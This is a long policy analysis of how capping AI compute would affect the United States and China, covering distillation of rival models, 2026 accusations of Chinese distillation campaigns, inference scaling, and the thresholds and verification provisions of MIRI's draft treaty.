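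But a copier still has to work out the details and then train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Epoch AI also cites an economic study that found a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. That benefit is real but far too small to make up for a tenfold gap in compute, and the leaders can copy the followers too.

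### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher," which is usually stronger. In the original technique, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A rival company normally sees only the teacher's finished answers and has to train on those. Strictly speaking, training on answers isn't distillation, but almost everyone now calls it that.

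AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

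DeepSeek's own experiments give some idea of how much ability survives the transfer. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for several Qwen models of different sizes, with these results on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
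| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student lost less than 5 points on MATH but more than 20 on GPQA. Epoch AI estimated that distillation had cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and at least a hundred on MATH. No single test is therefore a good measure of distillation, because a narrow skill takes much less compute to transfer than general ability.

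Two broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as the most that distillation could have saved. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

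Reductions in tokens and parameters don't translate directly into FLOP savings. Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation cuts the compute a compute-poor laboratory needs several-fold, but not tenfold. The student model also still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings.

Even a saving of that size would barely register under a compute cap. DeepSeek's examples came to about 4 billion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter student took roughly

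6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than 1% of the 10^23 FLOP of additional training that MIRI's draft would allow on an existing model. If the teacher belongs to a rival, the rival's chips generate the answers, so a cap on the chips held by the student's country would not count that computation either.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies and agencies say that Chinese laboratories have used American models heavily in this way. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's outputs to train competing models without permission.

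The alleged campaigns differed greatly in size. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, an assumption that Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, they produced roughly these amounts of text:

| Company | Exchanges, at least | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |

Compared with the amount of text DeepSeek used to distill R1 into Qwen, MiniMax would have collected more than 30 times as much, and DeepSeek less than half as much. Anthropic's figures are therefore much weaker evidence against DeepSeek, whose models started the debate about efficiency, than against MiniMax. But DeepSeek may have used other teacher models. In the same month, OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill American models, according to Defense One (2026).

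Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with high confidence, but outsiders can't check the account data behind that judgment. It also argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that export controls have failed, when that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic was an interested party, as it was in the debate over V3.

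The White House made the same charge on April 23 in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. He named no company. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He also conceded that they do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If he is right, a distilled model will look more efficient on popular benchmarks than it is.

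In a joint advisory issued on September 8 (AA26-251A), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, a charge Kratsios had made in July.

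U.S. agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but the release dates of the models they list are a problem. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1 include GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out in the summer of 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. But the $5.6 million paid for the original V3, and of the models listed, only some versions of GPT-4 were old enough to have contributed to it. SecureWorld also found no direct evidence in the agencies' advisory that the Chinese state directed the distillation campaigns, only an inference that it probably knew of them.

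China rejects all of these allegations. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the April claims "utterly groundless," according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). In July, China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), accused Washington of having no evidence and of applying a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it named none. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

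The Commerce Ministry's only technical argument is that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies. Pre-training takes months, so this is a fair objection to the idea that distillation explains a whole model. It is much weaker against distillation in the later stages of training, which needs only a few billion tokens. Anthropic observed MiniMax redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

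Public evidence of how much Chinese laboratories rely on distillation is limited. The papers Reuters reviewed show Chinese researchers training on American models' outputs, but only in modest projects, not in the models that rival Claude or GPT. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and their comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight such comparisons deserve. Just Security's article argues for sanctions on the Chinese laboratories but acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one of them.

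A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

American companies got better at blocking distillation in the autumn, which offers something closer to a test of how much losing it hurts Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026). These reports suggest that the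 loss hurts. However, a new American rule on overseas data centers also took effect on November 19, and Moonshot fears slower releases because of losing that compute, not because of distillation. Z.AI has also released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

### Borrowed efficiency under a cap

The best Chinese laboratories appear to be between one and three times as efficient as OpenAI. A several-fold saving from distillation could explain that entire advantage, though nobody has shown that it does. Under a common cap, it matters a lot whether a country developed its efficiency itself or gained it through distillation, because distillation requires access to a stronger model.

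Let e be the poor country's own efficiency, C its compute, and b the factor by which distillation multiplies the result. Let T be the effective compute of the best available teacher. If a student can catch up with its teacher but not overtake it through distillation alone, then

effective compute = the larger of e·C and min(b·e·C, T)

The table applies this to three versions of the poor country. All of them have a combined efficiency of 3 today. The teacher is the rich country's newest model, and the rich country has an efficiency of 1:

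| Cap (units) | Rich side | Poor side, e = 3, b = 1 | Poor side, e = 1.5, b = 2 | Poor side, e = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Without a cap, an outside observer couldn't tell the three versions apart. At a cap of 1 unit, the country that developed its own efficient methods leads by 3 to 1, while the one that borrowed all of its efficiency only ties. The popular argument that a common cap favors China therefore holds only if Chinese efficiency is mostly homegrown. If the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy, a common cap would be less risky for the United States than China's benchmark scores suggest.

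The limit at T is a simplification, because a student can learn from several teachers with different strengths and can improve further through its own reinforcement learning.

A cap on new training would also leave existing models in place. If the rich country's old model, with an effective compute of 10, is still available to customers, the country that borrows everything can keep distilling it and reach 3 with its 1 unit. But the rich country can also distill its old model, with full access to the model's probabilities, which again leaves the two countries about level.

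Old models matter more if the cap is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability. Until some model reaches that level, distillation alone can't get a student there, because no teacher is good enough. Once one does, a threefold saving from distillation means a rival can reproduce most of its abilities with a third of the compute. That is a reason to agree on a cap early, or to restrict access to the strongest existing models as well as new training.

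### If American progress stopped

*How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's set of proposals for slowing AI development inside the United States, comes closest to estimating how much China depends on American progress. The group, which forecasts the course of advanced AI, puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America.

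The proposal gives no derivation, but its two numbers imply that China would move at one-third to two-thirds of American laboratories' former pace, since it would need 12 months to cover what they covered in four to eight. Chinese models have stayed roughly the same distance behind American ones for years, so they must now be improving at about the same pace. On these figures, one-third to two-thirds of China's current rate of progress depends on the American frontier continuing to advance.

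The one-year figure assumes a halt in the United States alone, so it does not apply to a common cap. During an American halt, China could keep adding chips and training larger models, which a common cap would prevent wherever it binds China. American laboratories could keep improving their methods under a cap. But a low common cap would rule out the larger training runs behind much of the American lead, so new models from the two countries could become equally capable in well under a year.

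How the United States slows down also affects how much Chinese laboratories can borrow. One option in the AI Futures Project's proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. Answers from American models might then become cheaper and more plentiful for Chinese laboratories, but improve little from month to month. The group also warns that American companies could not currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. A thief gets the whole model and does not have to reconstruct it from its answers, so weak security could let American advances keep reaching rivals even if distillation stopped.

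### Chinese methods in American laboratories

China's own efficiency gains are also hard to keep at home. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish technical reports and release their models' parameters, which is more than the leading American companies do. At present, methods therefore spread more easily from China to the United States, while the most valuable model outputs go from the United States to China. Epoch AI points out that the compute-rich can copy the compute-poor, especially when the models are open, and that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature.

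A simple calculation shows how much of a lead would survive such copying. Suppose that only China finds new methods, that they multiply its efficiency by g each year, and that American laboratories adopt each one after a delay of t years. China's lead in efficiency then settles at g^t:

| Delay before adoption | Lead if g = 3 | Lead if g = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 1.3 |
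| 12 months | 3 | 1.57 |

The lower value of g is the rate at which public recipes and data improved with training compute held at 10^19 FLOP. Even at threefold annual progress, China could keep a threefold lead only if American laboratories took a year to adopt published methods and discovered nothing themselves in the meantime. The RoseTTAFold team needed seven months with much less information. An advantage in data might last longer, however, because a private collection of training data is probably harder to copy than a published design.

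American laboratories rarely disclose their methods, so there is little public evidence of how much they have taken from Chinese ones. Epoch AI mentions, only as hearsay, that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. American use of Chinese models is easier to see. China's Ministry of Commerce says that nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to open Chinese models.

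Chinese laboratories might become less open under a cap that gave both sides equal compute. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute gives up little by publishing a method, because the method could not have put it ahead. With equal compute, the same method might put it ahead, so it would have a reason to keep the method secret. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed. Unless a treaty required both sides to share their research, a common cap could make Chinese laboratories as secretive as American ones, and a Chinese lead would last longer than it would if they kept publishing as they do today.

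## Reasoning models: buying capability after training

Suppose American and Chinese labs copied each other until their methods were equally good, and a common cap held both to the same size of training run. Their models would be about equal, but the United States would still have several times as many chips to run them on. A few years ago, that would mainly have let American companies serve more customers. Now it would also let their models produce better answers, because a model's performance on a hard task depends on how much compute it can use during the task. Raising performance this way is called inference scaling.

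### From o1 to teams of agents

OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it can notice a mistake or try another approach. A chart that OpenAI published with o1, reproduced in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), shows that the model's accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose with more compute for reinforcement learning, and also when the finished model used more compute on each problem. OpenAI's later model o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

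A developer can also run a model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer. This works well in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. Elsewhere, the developer needs another way to choose, such as taking the most common answer. Agents in 2026 use tools such as a computer's command line and may work through hundreds of steps. Some systems divide a job among several agents.

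*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) argues that extra compute for reasoning improved early models such as o1 and R1 only up to the length of reasoning they had practiced in training. A model that had practiced with at most 100,000 tokens would do no better with a million. Some newer models keep improving well beyond the length they practiced. Tillman thinks that laboratories began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can tell whether it is making progress.

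### What more tokens buy

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how extra compute affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours on cybersecurity tasks. Raising the budget twentyfold, to 50 million tokens, increased the time horizon about sevenfold, to about 14 hours.

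Some of those tokens reflect the size of the job. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this shouldn't count as inference scaling, since a longer task also costs more when a human does it. The distinction matters for judging whether AI is becoming uneconomical, but it matters less under a compute cap, because someone has to supply the chips either way.

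The benefit varies greatly between kinds of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six American models far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow on five benchmarks. The last column divides their average gains by the number of times the budget doubled:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
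|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

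TerminalBench scores rose little in total only because the usual budget was already close to the larger one. HealthBench scores hardly improved even with 625 times the tokens. The FrontierMath result is shaky because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

These figures also somewhat overstate the models' ability, because a model could keep submitting answers and got credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the experimenters told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they didn't. Real users often can't supply that information, so more compute helps most on tasks where answers are easy to check.

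### How much training compute inference can replace

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla, then a fellow at MIRI, wanted to know whether inference scaling would undermine MIRI's proposed limits. He grouped public test results by the models' training compute and compared the best models in each group. To score 70% on the science benchmark GPQA, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

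By those counts, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more. Ruiloba Portilla's own figure is 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. Both fall within the range of an older Epoch AI estimate he cites, that cutting training compute by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. The underlying data are limited, and the training compute figures for most closed models are estimates.

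The rate also counts tokens, and each token takes less compute in a smaller model. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters, so fourteen times the tokens would take only four or five times as many operations.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP per run is therefore weaker than it looks. On tasks like these, a developer with enough chips could get roughly the performance of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, about the amount used to train V4-Pro. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might even match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute.

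Ruiloba Portilla doubts this, although his estimate of the tokens needed is close to Ord's. At his rates, replacing three orders of magnitude of training would take 3,000 to 16,000 times the tokens. They differ over whether a model can make use of so many. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, performance levels off at some number of tokens for every generation of models, and models with more training compute do better at any budget. Ord also acknowledges such plateaus, which often appear after a few orders of magnitude.

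The evidence supports the exchange rate up to a factor of about ten in training compute, and beyond that it is mostly extrapolation. However, Ruiloba Portilla finds that newer models can usually use more tokens before they plateau, and McFadyen and colleagues found the same on FrontierMath. Ruiloba Portilla's data also leave out parallel attempts, so they may understate what a determined developer could do.

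### Equal models, seven times the inference

Imagine that two countries have trained identical models under a common cap, but one has seven times as much compute for running them. This is roughly the real ratio of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Let the poor country's chips process 10 trillion tokens a day and the rich country's 70 trillion. The rich country can use its advantage in several ways, though it can use each chip for only one of them at a time:

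| Use of the compute | Poor side | Rich side |
|---|---|---|
| More copies: tasks a day at 2.5 million tokens each | 4 million | 28 million |
| Longer work: time horizon if each side does 4 million tasks a day | 2 hours | About 7 hours |
| More attempts: chance of solving a problem that one attempt solves 10% of the time | 10% | 52% |
| Research effort with the same human staff | 1 | 3.5 |
| Research effort if AI does all the research | 1 | Up to 7 |

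The first row is the simplest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and argues that a country's compute determines how many it can employ, even if its rival's models are just as good. RAND was defending export controls, but the argument applies equally under a common cap on training.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. If the total were 100 million and the two countries' shares stayed the same, the United States would have 72 million and China 10 million.

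The time horizon in the second row comes from AISI's curve. If the curve is smooth between its two measured points, using seven times the tokens lengthens the time horizon about 3.5-fold. By the exchange rate, that increase is worth about 4 to 5.4 times the training compute. Ord cites a wider range, in which ten times the inference is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training. On that range, seven times the tokens would be worth 2.5 to 7 times the training compute.

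The chance that at least one of seven parallel attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^7, where p is each attempt's chance of success. Seven attempts raise a 50% chance to 99%, but a 1% chance to only 7%. They don't help with a problem the model can never solve. These figures are optimistic, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, and someone still has to recognize the right answer.

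The research figures apply Whitfill and Wu's formula, with the same assumptions as before, to a sevenfold advantage in compute.

Returns diminish in all of these uses except the first, where they stay steady as long as there is more work to do. In related cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. At that rate, seven times the budget, or about 2.8 doublings, would add only about 2.8 times as many points as a single doubling. Redwood Research expects even worse returns once a task is near the limit of a model's ability. Purely as an illustration, it suggests that doubling the time horizon might take eight times the compute.

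*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) concludes from this that if inference has diminishing returns, as training does, the advantage of having more compute for it should shrink as everyone's compute grows. That is a reasonable argument about the quality of a single answer, but it doesn't apply to the number of answers, because a country with seven times the chips can still produce seven times as many.

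The compute-poor country can also concentrate its compute. With 10 trillion tokens a day, it can give 200,000 tasks a day the full 50 million tokens that AISI tested. If its army or best laboratory has a few thousand important problems, it can work on each as hard as its rival can. It runs short when it tries to give everyone else's problems the same effort.

### Shortages in China

DeepSeek was short of chips when it released V4 in April 2026. According to CFR, the company admitted that the shortage kept it from offering V4-Pro to most customers, even though it had optimized the model to run on Huawei chips. A company can train a strong model on a limited number of chips over several months, but it needs enough chips to serve all its customers at once.

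In November the shortage began to affect DeepSeek's free users. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026), some people got a notice after less than two hours that they had reached their daily limit. DeepSeek also cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters and stopped letting people resume long conversations after a week of inactivity, or in some cases three days. In the notices, DeepSeek blamed a lack of computing power.

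*调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (冀, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had at least five partial outages from October on, including one that lasted five hours. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that his team knew what to build and how to train it, but that a lack of compute was holding it back.

This is good evidence of a shortage, but China's small share of the world's chips doesn't explain all of the shortage, because demand was also growing extremely fast. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November, the most of any model in the world. Few companies could add chips at that rate. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply worldwide.

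DeepSeek also chose to limit free users and not developers who pay for access. Its app has no paid plan, so the company lost no subscriptions by turning free users away. The new American rule on rented overseas chips cannot have caused the limits, because users were already reporting them on November 16. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, dates the rule's announcement to the same day.

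### Cheaper answers from the same chips

Chinese developers have responded by making models that need less compute to run. V4's sparse attention is the best example. On texts of a million tokens, it reduces the work per token to 27% of what the older method requires, so the same chips can, in principle, process 3.7 times as many tokens. If the rich country in the example kept using the older method, its sevenfold advantage on such texts would shrink to 1.9-fold.

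But DeepSeek has published the newer method, and once both countries use it, the ratio returns to seven to one. The poor country can serve users it had to turn away, while the rich one gains seven times as many additional tokens.

The savings are also much smaller in short conversations, and they have not made long ones cheap enough to offer for free, since DeepSeek's November limits cut those off.

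Raw computing power is an imperfect measure of how much inference a country can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Two countries with the same total FLOP could therefore run very different numbers of agents. A treaty that equalized FLOP might still favor the side with chips better suited to inference.

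### When inference is part of training

A cap on training has to distinguish training from inference, and reinforcement learning makes that difficult. A model like R1 generates practice answers during training, and generating them is inference, the same work the chips would do for a customer.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model generates each answer once and trains on it once, generation uses a quarter of the compute. If a developer instead has the model generate 16 answers of equal length and trains it only on the best one, generation uses 32 operations for every 6 spent on training, or 84% of the total.

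If MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training counts only the training step, a developer could train a model the size of V3 on about 450 billion tokens. Selecting those tokens from a pool 16 times as large would take another 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP of inference, bringing the total to more than six times the limit. A country with plenty of inference compute could exploit this loophole far more easily than one already turning users away.

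The EU's AI Act closes this loophole by counting the practice answers as training. But a company could save the answers it gives paying customers and, a year later, train on the ones that worked. At the time, nobody could have said whether the chips producing those answers were serving customers or training a model.

In the most worrying version, a model improves itself repeatedly. A developer lets the model think for a long time, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long thinking, and then repeats the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. After 40 days, it had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, it still reached 3,055, so much of what it had gained from inference had become part of the model.

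Go has clear rules and a definite winner, and Ord was unsure in 2025 whether the method would work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe laboratories using it, but he points out that it is becoming more affordable, estimating that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index falls about 73-fold a year. If the method works broadly, a limit on training that ignores inference would restrain the compute-rich side very little.

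### Capping training runs or all compute

A cap on training runs does not reduce the rich country's sevenfold inference advantage, and may make it more valuable. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* explains that a developer with spare compute can either run more copies of its model or train a better one that needs less inference for the same output. Once a cap blocks the larger training run, the developer uses the spare compute for more copies, longer reasoning and research.

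This undercuts the popular argument that a common cap favors China. In runs of equal size, the best Chinese labs' efficiency advantage is probably equivalent to at most about three times the training compute. Seven times the inference compute is equivalent to roughly four to five times the training compute, if the compute-rich side uses all of it to work longer on each task. American systems would then usually still do better on tasks where extra inference helps, but they might not on other tasks, or if the true exchange rate between inference and training compute is near the bottom of Ord's range.

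A cap on all AI compute removes the inference advantage too. If both countries had to make do with the poor country's chips, each would have to divide them between training and serving users. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a rule for the cheapest split. If β orders of magnitude more training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference, the share for training should be

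α / (α + β)

With Ruiloba Portilla's token counts, α is 1.2 and β is 1, so about 55% of compute would go to training and 45% to inference. Under this kind of cap, Chinese savings on inference would matter more, at least until American labs adopted the same methods.

To reach this equality, the rich country would have to give up six sevenths of its chips at a time when demand already exceeds supply. That would include chips used for services unrelated to building more powerful AI, such as answering office workers' questions and writing companies' software. Enforcement would also be harder, because a large training run works best in one enormous data center, whereas inference can run in many smaller ones that inspectors would have to find.

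A cap on research compute, which Parrack considered, would spare ordinary services. To enforce it, inspectors would have to distinguish customers' requests from practice answers, and agents working for customers from agents doing AI research, even though all of these run as inference on the same chips.

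## Two draft US-China agreements and how they treat algorithms

The caps compared so far limit chips or operations but not algorithms. The country with better methods therefore leads once compute is equal, and any fixed cap becomes looser as methods improve. A treaty could address both problems by also regulating algorithms, either by halting research on them or by making both countries share what they find. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would halt the research, while the plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 relies mainly on sharing.

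### MIRI's thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft has three thresholds:

| Threshold | What happens above it | Main reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
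| 10^24 FLOP | New training runs are illegal | It is below the level where the authors expect danger from current methods, with some room for better ones |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of a finished model is illegal | Many strong models are already downloadable, so a treaty can't stop people using them but can prevent large modifications |
| 10^22 FLOP | Runs need advance approval and monitoring | Hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed harmless |

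The draft counts the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic would not reduce its counted compute.

MIRI calls the choice of 10^24 a gamble and compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It hopes that AI becomes unacceptably dangerous only above the level of the best existing models, but it isn't sure how far above, so it keeps the limit below them as a precaution.

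V3 shows how tight this limit is. DeepSeek used about 3.3 times the permitted compute to train it. Under the treaty, DeepSeek could have trained the same model on 4.5 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion. Or it could have shrunk the model and the data equally, to about 20 billion active parameters and 8 trillion tokens. With the logarithmic rule for capability, the cost of the cap is the number of doublings by which each model exceeds it:

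| Model | Country | Training FLOP | Doublings above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 4.9 × 10^24 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 | United States | 5 × 10^26 | 9.0 |

So the cap would bind both countries, although the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. It would restrict American companies more, but a Chinese laboratory that retrained even its 2024 model would break the treaty.

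All of these models would stay legal to use, because the draft covers only new training. When it took effect, American companies would still have the better models and far more chips to run them on. But Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The lead in existing models would last for a while, but American companies could no longer extend it by training larger ones.

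### Lowering the limits and banning research

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a laboratory could train a model as good as V3 within the limit after about 13 months. If it falls 1.57-fold a year, the rate measured for public recipes and data at small scale, that would take about 32 months.

The treaty's members could respond by lowering the thresholds. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, they would have to agree to cut the limit by two thirds each year to offset the gains.

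Algorithmic efficiency gives neither country a special reason to refuse an agreement, at least under the logarithmic rule. Once a common limit binds both countries, each loses 1.6 doublings of compute if the limit is cut to a third, however efficient its algorithms are.

Monitoring is harder to tighten. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside inspected facilities. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the coalition would have to reduce that allowance to a single chip within about two and a half years to keep the same control over capabilities. Eventually it would have to monitor consumer computers, a step Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

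This is their first reason for banning research that would make training more efficient. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, and credit the Transformer alone with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, or about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip limits would hardly matter. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

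The restrictions also cover better AI chips and better ways of making them. These limits could matter more to China than the limits on algorithms, because its chip factories are behind. If catching up with foreign factories counted as an advance, the treaty would preserve much of the American lead in compute. Chinese companies could still buy chips abroad, since the treaty presumes approval for sales to members.

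### Could anyone detect banned research?

The strongest check applies to training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers could use only methods on an approved whitelist and would have to show inspectors all their code and data before starting. Inspectors from both the United States and China would be on site, and either could refuse permission. A laboratory that secretly found a better algorithm could not openly use it in a run of this size.

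The coalition would try to find the research itself by interviewing former AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. But tens of millions of people may have some basic technical knowledge of AI, so the program would depend on advanced work staying concentrated in a small group.

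Small experiments are the obvious way around this. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, found that about half of the 36 innovations he studied would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, half the size of the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. The draft also allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, but these require consensus in the Executive Council, so either founding member could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

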